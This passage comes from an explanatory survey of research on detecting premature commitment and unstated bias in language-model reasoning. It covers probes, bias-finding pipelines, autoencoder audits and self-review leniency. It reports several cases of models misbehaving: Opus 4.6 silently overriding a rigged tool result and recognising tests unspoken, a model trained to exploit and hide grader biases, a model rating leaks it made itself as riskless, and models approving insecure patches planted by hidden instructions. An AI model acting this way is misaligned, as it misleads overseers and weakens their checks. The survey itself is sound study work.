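Other probes try to predict which answer the model will give, whether it is right or wrong. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used mean-difference probes at the last token before the reasoning. They trained the probes on 500 yes-or-no questions per task and tested them on another 500. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

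| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy when answering directly | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most. Probes on the other four models Cox and colleagues tested had AUCs of only 0.69 to 0.78 on that task. This suggests that the models often work out such answers while writing, so a probe can't read them in advance.

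In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, throughout their reasoning. Probes that used a single token's activations performed near chance. The researchers then used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine their activations. These predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning on MMLU, but on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions their accuracy began near chance and rose gradually.

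In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs on MMLU (41%), the probe gave the model's final answer at least 90% probability from the first step to the last. In one of these runs, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text reads like deliberation even though the answer already seems settled.

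Researchers can also look for an early answer with the activation-describing tool in *Committed Before Reasoning* instead of a trained probe. The tool needs no separate training for each task, but its results depend on how the researcher words the question.

### The next word or the final answer

Even a correct early probe reading may not mean that the model has made a decision. If the triage model is about to write "panic attack", the activation at the preceding token must contain the information needed to produce those words. A probe could therefore detect "panic attack" when the model is mentioning it only to rule it out.

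Han and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several candidates and selected runs where the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but later answered correctly. In each run, they took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate.

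In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was 96.6% accurate, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was only 22.1% accurate, against 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer. When the researchers added a weak signal for the final answer to the activations, the probe detected it. But the models could still have represented the answer in another form that the probe missed.

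The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The table also includes two other models that Han and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | When the probe read the activations | Accuracy for the final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 16 tokens before the answer | 18% | about 18% |
| | 4 tokens before | 39% | about 18% |
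| | 1 token before | 86% | about 18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU-Redux | A quarter of the way through the reasoning | 29% | 27% |
| | End of the reasoning | 92% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Before the model first mentioned its final answer | 73% | about 28% |
| | After it first mentioned it | 90% | about 28% |

On the puzzles, an accurate reading would give almost no lead time. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the probe could often read the final answer before the model mentioned it, and could read it more easily than the next option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply finding the correct option.

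Han and colleagues changed the model, task, probe and reading positions together, so the reason the two results differ is unclear. The R1-Distill-Qwen-7B probe performed poorly early on, possibly because it could use only 64 tokens at a time. The Qwen3-8B probe, like those of Boppana and colleagues, could combine information from the whole reasoning so far.

Han and colleagues also edited the model's activations on the puzzles, replacing the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This test was exploratory, and an earlier attempt to steer the final answer had failed, but the result suggests that an edit can change the next word and may still not change the final answer.

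### Justified confidence or premature commitment

A probe can sometimes read a model's answer before the model explains it simply because the question is easy and the model already knows the fact, and there is nothing wrong with that. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU when the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the early answers were evidently as good as the ones the model would have reached later.

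A probe's prediction can also change after it reaches high confidence. In another of their examples, the question asked what a piece of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the model's reasoning, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer. A monitor that treated 90% confidence as a final commitment would have raised an alarm or stopped the model before this correction.

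*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with the answer the model would give if asked to stop at that point, then testing whether that answer persists and whether edits change it. In its arithmetic experiments, probes could read parts of the calculation early in the reasoning, but the model's own answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end.

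Persistence still doesn't distinguish justified confidence from premature commitment, because a well-founded answer should persist too. The two differ when new evidence should change the answer. In triage, researchers could select patients for whom the probe gives "panic attack" a probability of at least 90% before the model sees the oxygen reading. They could then supply either a normal reading or a low one of 90%, and run each case with and without the model's written guess.

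Suppose that, after the low reading, the model moves to level 2 in 85% of runs with the guess removed. If it does so in 83% of runs with the guess left in, its early confidence was open to revision and the guess did little harm. If it does so in only 40% of runs with the guess left in, the guess is keeping the model from using the evidence. If the rate is low with or without the guess, the model is failing to respond to the reading for some other reason, such as anchoring on the nurse's notes. A probe would be useful for detecting premature commitment if its early score predicted which patients the model would fail to reassess.

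In related tests, Cox and colleagues changed the model's reasoning rather than the evidence. For each model and task, they took 50 runs in which the model had originally been right and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most 20% of runs for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so in most cases the model did not need its written reasoning. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, even though the probe had predicted its answers on that task with an AUC of 0.956.

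A fair test must also include misleading evidence. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer after every new sentence would appear to respond well to evidence. When Cox and colleagues inserted faulty reasoning for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms. The probes had predicted answers on that task almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

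## Finding biases that the written reasoning leaves out

A probe can find only a bias that somebody has specified in advance. A hospital that suspects its triage model of treating women differently can collect labelled examples and train a probe on them. It would probably not think to train one for the formality of the nurse's notes, and formality may never appear in the model's written reasoning either. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding biases that nobody has specified. Some compare the texts a model writes, and others search its activations.

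### Proposing biases and testing them

Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated pipeline that needs only a model's outputs. It looks for what they call unverbalized biases, factors that shift the model's decisions but that the model cites as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. For loan applications, the pipeline works like this:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts. OpenAI's o3 model reads three from each group and proposes factors that could affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's responses.
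2. For each factor, GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it. Another language model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the proposals.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it already cites a factor in more than 30% of its responses, the pipeline drops that factor.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions lean in one direction. The test is stricter when there are more factors, because some would otherwise pass by luck.
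5. At every stage, GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed, and the pipeline drops any factor that the model cited too often.

The researchers used the pipeline to test seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. They also found biases that earlier manual studies of these tasks had not covered. Three models approved more loans when the application showed good English, and two did so when its tone was formal. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

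Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 decisions in 2,500. For one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it described the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one response and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither response mentioned religion, so a person who read only one of them would have seen an ordinary financial argument.

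To check the pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemma-3-27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so. The pipeline caught 85% of these 40 secret biases. All six misses occurred because GPT-5-mini mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the bias. The test therefore provides little information about the pipeline's main weakness, its inability to find a factor that o3 never proposes.

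A model can also be biased even when the pipeline finds no unverbalized biases. The pipeline found none in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because the model mentioned most demographic factors. In loan decisions, the model described such factors as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline counts such a remark as a mention, so it would drop the factor even if the factor had changed the decision.

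### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss a biased answer if the reasoning shows no bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from BBQ, the benchmark about social groups, and the larger Llama-3-70B judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation was positive for most kinds of bias but never reached 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

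Suppose that a model writes out its reasoning for 1,000 answers, and that 200 of the answers are biased and the reasoning is biased for 200, though not always the same 200. If the correlation between the two is 0.56, about 130 of the biased answers would come with biased reasoning. A monitor that identified biased reasoning without error would miss the other 70 biased answers and raise 70 false alarms. At a correlation of 0.30, it would catch only 88 biased answers.

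The true link may be stronger than the measured correlations. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, even though a model can get a BBQ question wrong by misreading it or by choosing the answer that goes against the stereotype. Llama-3-70B probably also mislabelled some of the reasoning. Both kinds of error tend to lower a correlation.

The reasoning does affect the answer. When the researchers gave a model biased reasoning that it had written itself, its score on BBQ fell, and unbiased reasoning generally raised it. Part of this effect may come from the model copying a conclusion, since unbiased reasoning about an ambiguous question usually contains the correct answer, which is that there isn't enough information.

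A model can also reach a biased answer without writing anything prejudiced. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) labelled 257 pieces of reasoning by hand, trained classifiers on them and ran the classifiers on another 27,308. Some biased answers came with explicit gender bias. In other cases the model contradicted its own reasoning, exploited the wording of the question, replaced the facts it was given or appealed to an outside authority. Feng and colleagues likewise found that only a minority of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on BBQ came with stereotyped reasoning steps.

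### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Another approach ignores the reasoning and looks at how often a model gives each answer. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked a model the same question 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times in one conversation where it could see its earlier answers. The B-score of an answer $a$ is the difference between its shares in the two settings:

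$$B(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

When GPT-4o was asked to pick a random digit, it chose 7 about 70% of the time across separate conversations but only about 10% of the time when asked repeatedly in one conversation, which gives 7 a B-score of about 0.6. The researchers tested eight models, all from 2024, on 36 questions, shuffling the options each time. This table shows how often, on average, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer.

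| Type of question | Example | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% |

When the model was asked for random choices, seeing its earlier answers reduced its bias, so the gain of the loop was negative. This doesn't fit a simple account in which every answer makes the same answer more likely next time. A possible explanation is that a long run of sevens would visibly fail the request for randomness.

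The results on hard questions are more puzzling. Nam and colleagues also had users repeat a question, and their models increasingly copied the wrong answer in the history. But Nam and colleagues planted identical wrong answers there, while the models of Vo and colleagues wrote their own earlier answers, which could vary after a few turns. A model may also take a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors matters.

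Looking only for high B-scores can miss a self-reinforcing bias. Suppose a triage model chooses level 4 in 40% of separate conversations, but in 90% of turns when it can see its earlier answers. A self-reinforcing bias would look like this, yet the B-score for level 4 would be 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and Vo and colleagues interpret a negative score as a bias against an answer.

A bias of constant strength has a score near zero. GPT-4o voted for Biden over Trump in both settings, and the researchers treat this as a genuine preference. But a triage model that always rated women's chest pain as less urgent would also score zero, even though that preference is the problem. The method also needs 60 answers to assess one question, so it is more practical for testing a model in advance than for monitoring each patient's case.

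### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling works poorly when a model makes the same mistake each time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. A model that sees a later clause without this definition applies the usual meaning and wrongly concludes that a distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't listed.

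DeepSeek V4 Flash first got 229 of 761 questions about invented workplace vocabularies wrong. When Wu and Xiao asked each question ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them. A majority vote would still have been wrong on 142. These are plain errors caused by missing information. Each sample was independent, so the errors didn't come from a self-reinforcing loop.

Redefined common words caused the most errors, and the warning signs were weakest for those errors. Disagreement between samples separated wrong from right answers with an AUC of only 0.56, and the model's stated confidence did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.46. A second model would not have been an independent check either. DeepSeek also made 78% of the errors that the much stronger GPT-6 Astra made on the same questions, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

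Supplying the document's own definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition that DeepSeek wrote from its general knowledge raised it only to 71%. In real contracts, the documents' own definitions fixed only about half of the errors. Language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 of them, mostly disputed ones, and found that 14 were invalid or poorly supported. Removing those 14 hardly changed the results.

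Reading activations would not solve this problem, because activations can only reveal information that the model has but doesn't write down. If nothing in the text indicates the special meaning, the activations can't contain it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of ingredients. Researchers don't choose the ingredients, which are called features. The network learns them from a large number of activations. In a common version, it turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild the activation:

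$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and the network approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. An activation from the triage notes might be 4.1 times the "chest pain" direction, plus 2.3 times the "woman" direction and 0.8 times the "stress at work" direction.

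The network doesn't supply these names. Somebody, or another language model, has to look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and work out what they have in common. In October 2023, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extracted a large number of interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer. (Anthropic is the company that develops Claude.)

A feature for a patient's sex would show that the model represents sex, which is harmless unless that representation improperly changes the triage level. Missing features are a more serious problem for an audit. A sparse autoencoder may split a concept across several features or never learn it. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, sparse autoencoders failed to isolate race.

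### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that replaces the list of features with a written description. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, the method uses two modules that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

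$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. If the description omits something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be worse.

The two copies can't do this at first, and early runs that skipped a preparatory stage sometimes produced garbled text. For that stage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, reconstructions typically captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations.

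Reinforcement learning then improved both modules together. The verbalizer received a higher reward when its descriptions led to a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to predict the original activations from those descriptions. A penalty kept the descriptions close to ordinary language. After training, the modules captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

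Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt entirely in English. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected, and later found, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They probably couldn't have trained a probe for this, since nobody would have thought to look for it.

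Opus 4.6 did something similar to the triage model that explains away an oxygen reading. Researchers gave it a sum to solve with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. A separate method for tracing computations supported this account. An early answer can therefore override later evidence without the text showing it, although this example involves only one step and the early answer was correct.

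The descriptions also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as recognised if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, the model recognised more than 5% of the transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 it never wrote about being tested. The same measure flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations. This matters for bias audits because a model that recognises a fairness test might behave better in it than it would with real applicants.

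Another experiment compared natural language autoencoders directly with sparse autoencoders. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated the model with natural language autoencoders could identify the underlying cause of these habits without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not the reason behind them. However, the verbalizer had the advantage of starting as a copy of the biased model, so some of its descriptions may have come from that model's training rather than from the activation.

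### How a false description can sound right

The descriptions often contain false statements. When the verbalizer received an activation from a text about Korean historical records, its description included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details.

Such errors can arise while the verbalizer is being trained. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the verbalizer first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which may be wrong. The later reward doesn't necessarily correct them, because it measures how well a description helps rebuild the activation, not whether each claim is true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right theme were more useful than unrelated ones, so a verbalizer can be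 rewarded for a false claim that fits the theme.

Bias audits face an additional risk because the verbalizer is also a language model and may reproduce common stereotypes. Given an activation that represents only "chest pain" and "emergency notes", it might write "anxious female patient" because such phrases often occur together. The hospital would then wrongly attribute the verbalizer's stereotype to the triage model.

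Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. However, they could only check claims about the input text, because there is no independent record of the model's internal reasoning. Even a true description may leave out whether an influence changed the outcome, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The blogger jaisood examined two released versions in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* and concluded that they can describe an influence but don't show whether it had this effect.

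Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline could supply that missing test. If descriptions of a triage model's activations repeatedly mentioned the formality of the notes, researchers could write formal and informal versions of each note and count how many triage levels changed. The descriptions would suggest factors that o3 might miss, and researchers would use the paired test to discard those with no effect on decisions.

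The descriptions take a lot of compute to generate, which limits how widely anyone could use them. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 600-token triage answer would take about 300,000 tokens. A probe needs only a small calculation for each token.

### Whether reasoning removes a bias or only changes the answer

Asking a model to reason might reduce its bias internally or only make the answer look better. Pearman and colleagues tested this for gender bias in five models, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". Every question was ambiguous, so the correct answer was always "unknown". The table gives the share of correct answers on BBQ and on SocioEconomicQA, a newer benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training.

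| Model | BBQ, direct answer | BBQ, with reasoning | SocioEconomicQA, direct answer | SocioEconomicQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43% | 76% | 22% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 93% |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 99% | 85% | 68% |

Reasoning helped the two models that had done worst without it, but it made QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, considerably worse on the newer benchmark.

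In the three Qwen models, certain attention heads focused more on whichever option the model was about to choose, the stereotyped one or its opposite. Reasoning made this attention more balanced, but probes trained on the activations could still usually predict whether the model would choose the stereotyped option, the opposite one or "unknown". Pearman and colleagues conclude that reasoning corrects the bias only superficially.

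The probes don't establish this. They predict which type of answer the model gives, and even a model without gender bias would need to represent its choice of "unknown" to write it. The researchers also warn that information may have leaked between their training and test examples, which would make the probes look better than they were.

A better test would take questions on which the model chooses the stereotype when it answers directly but "unknown" after reasoning, and compare them with questions on which it chooses "unknown" both times. If a probe could tell the two groups apart at the end of the reasoning, on new questions of similar wording and difficulty, some trace of the original preference would have survived. Researchers would then need to remove that trace and see whether later answers changed.

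*The First Impression Problem* (2025) provides some evidence about how long such a trace might last. It describes reasoning models that form an internal guess as soon as they read the question. Intervening on this guess changed how much the models wrote, and attention to the question during later reflection appeared to reactivate it, which led to needless rechecking. The paper hypothesizes that the guess gradually loses influence as the reasoning grows longer and attention to the question weakens. If so, a hidden first impression could fade during an answer instead of reinforcing itself, though it might return each time the model attended to the question again.

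## Asking the model to catch and correct its own bias

Asking the model to review its answer is the easiest safeguard against bias. It takes one extra instruction and needs no probe, labelled examples or access to activations. Asking in the same conversation takes less compute than starting a new one, because the model can reuse its computation on the earlier text.

But when the model reviews its answer in the same conversation, it still sees its earlier text. In the triage case, it would read its guess of a panic attack and the explanations based on it before judging them. If that text makes the model more lenient, the review continues the loop by adding a statement that level 4 is right.

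### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own words. In one version of a question, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui makes the model's reply begin with the same wrong answer. The difference in how often the model reaches the right answer gives its blind spot:

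$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a trained reasoning mode and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the questions were arithmetic or mathematics.

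The two versions differ both in who made the error and in when the model has to correct it. The model corrects a user's error at the start of a new reply, but it has to interrupt a reply already under way to correct its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Moving an error into the user's message also helps much less when the error is one a model actually made. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have involved things the models did not know.

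Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. In Feng and colleagues' study, models often wrote "wait" or "but" after a planted stereotype and then justified it. These results seem to conflict, possibly because Tsui added the word in every case, while the models in Feng's study wrote it only in some, and because a wrong sum is easier to check than a stereotype.

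Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction-tuning datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

### Leniency towards its own actions

Developers can also ask a model to approve its own work, as when a coding assistant reviews its own patch (a change to a program) before anyone uses it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different formats. In the baseline, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model writes the action and rates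 it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the last two formats than in the baseline.

One experiment used patches for real software problems, and some of the patches passed the software's own tests. When the model rated the patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, mainly because the model rated the faulty patches higher.

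Another test used insecure patches that models had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when reviewing its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

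The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action it was rating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributing formats, the AUC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone can't explain the leniency. Failing to understand a bug can't explain it either, because the model would then also miss the bug in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own output in some way, but they did not investigate how.

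Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias either.

Seven of ten models were harsher on essays they had not written when the essays appeared to be their own. A developer who tests self-review on a fixed set of outside examples could therefore conclude that it is strict enough, and then find that it fails on the model's own work. A hospital would need to test the review on triage levels the model itself had assigned.

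### Ten rounds of revision

*Pride and Prejudice* followed self-assessment over repeated rounds. A model translated a text, listed and scored its own errors, and then revised the translation. It kept the revision only if its own score went up. Each round used only the latest version and the latest feedback. With $s_i$ for the model's score of translation $i$ and $q_i$ for its true quality, self-bias is the average difference:

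$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - q_i)$$

To measure true quality, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba to English before and after the revisions. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its translations after ten rounds of revision by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. Neither model's translations measurably improved.

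In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", and raised the score it gave its own work from −11 to 0. The human score was −11 for both the first and last versions.

Keeping only the revisions with higher scores may explain part of this growth, because any rater sometimes scores a text too high by chance and this rule favours those texts. The paper found a similar effect without any revision. Mixtral overrated a single translation by 12.4 points on average, but when it picked the best of 32 separate attempts by its own scores, it overrated the winner by 18.5. Self-bias can therefore grow without any influence from the model's earlier text.

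Feedback from a separate evaluator that could see the correct translation reduced the bias and improved the translations. Nobody can give such an evaluator the correct triage level while the patient is waiting.

These models are now several generations old. Khullar and colleagues found that newer ones, including GPT-5, still overrate their own work in a single review, but their results don't show whether the bias grows over further rounds.

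### What reflection changes in the activations

A review could also change how the model represents people, even if its answer stays the same. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word's associations are.

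They first trained a linear probe to separate the activations of 25 pleasant words from those of 25 unpleasant ones, and used the probe's scores to measure valence. On a separate list of words, the scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.75 and 0.87.

The models then read descriptions of a person with twelve attributes, such as white or black, tall or short, and heterosexual or homosexual. They had to say whether each description matched common expectations, contradicted them or could not be evaluated. Next, the researchers told the models to make sure their understanding did not rely on stereotypes, and repeated the description. Both times, they measured valence at the word "person". In an unbiased model, this valence should not depend on the person's race or sexual orientation.

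After reflection, the variance of valence across all descriptions fell by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model. An instruction without explicit guidance still reduced it by 69% on average, so reading the description a second time may account for some of the change. Some of the variance was also harmless, because the attributes included "smart" and "stupid", and "stupid" is unpleasant by definition.

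The results for individual attributes were less favourable. For each pair of opposites, such as white and black, Zhang and colleagues divided the difference in average valence by the standard deviation across all descriptions. This standardised gap shrank in 52.9% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 69.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, with the other two models in between. They don't report how many of the remaining cases were real increases, but they found statistically significant increases in all four models and conclude that reflection can amplify bias.

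However, the standardised gap can grow even when the actual gap shrinks. Suppose that reflection reduces the gap between two groups from 10 to 6, and the standard deviation from 20 to 10. The standardised gap rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the model now treats the groups more alike. The overall variance fell so much that some of the reported amplification may come from the smaller standard deviation rather than a larger gap.

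The models' answers provide clearer evidence of unequal treatment. Llama-3-8B initially labelled some descriptions as contradicting expectations. After reflection, it changed its answer to the neutral "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those with "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual".

### Training a model to revise its reasoning

If a simple instruction is unreliable, training might teach a model to correct itself better. Feng and colleagues, who had planted stereotypes at the start of models' reasoning, developed a training method called Self-Debias and applied it to Qwen3-8B. It has three stages:

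1. The model learns from 10,000 BBQ questions with unbiased reasoning written by GPT-4o. It practises producing this reasoning from the question alone, and also from the question plus a biased response and an instruction to correct it.
2. The model learns to prefer a fair continuation of some reasoning to a biased one.
3. The model answers 5,000 new questions without answer keys and revises each response three times. If the last three versions reach the same conclusion, training favours the final version over the first. The researchers run this stage twice.

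The second stage is meant to correct the biased part of the reasoning and leave the rest alone. Both continuations start from the same prefix $p$, the reasoning up to a certain step. For a question $x$, a fair continuation $y^+$ and a biased one $y^-$, training tries to increase the margin

$$r = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,p)}$$

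Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the fair continuation and halves that of the biased one, $r$ rises from 0 to about 0.14. The probability of the prefix does not appear in the formula, so changing it does not affect $r$.

In triage, the prefix might record chest pain and a pulse of 124. One continuation would include a blood clot as a possible cause, and the other would attribute the symptoms to a bad week at work. Training would favour the first continuation without discouraging the model from recording the pulse.

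A model could raise its average margin by improving only on easy questions. Feng and colleagues therefore add a term based on Jain's fairness index, a measure from network engineering. For a batch of $B$ questions, it is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_j r_j\right)^2}{B\sum_j r_j^2}$$

The index is 1 when all margins are equal, and $1/B$ when one question has all the margin and the others have none. The training objective also keeps the first stage's loss so that the model doesn't lose what it learned in that stage.

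Limiting the preference to the continuation seems to help, since the average score fell from 80.8 to 78.5 when the researchers applied it to whole responses. But in this stage they cut the reasoning at a random step rather than where somebody had detected bias, so the model learns to prefer a fair continuation but gets no direct practice in finding where the bias began.

They tested the models on six fairness benchmarks and two general ones, first with direct answers and then after an instruction to review them.

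| Model | Average, direct answer | Average, after self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 70.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 | −13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 42.8 | −9.5 |
| Self-Debias, after stage 1 | 80.6 | 80.9 | +0.3 |
| Self-Debias, after stage 2 | 80.8 | 81.3 | +0.5 |
| Self-Debias, stage 3, first round | 81.3 | 81.8 | +0.5 |
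| Self-Debias, stage 3, second round | 81.7 | 82.1 | +0.4 |

### Whether the training broke the loop

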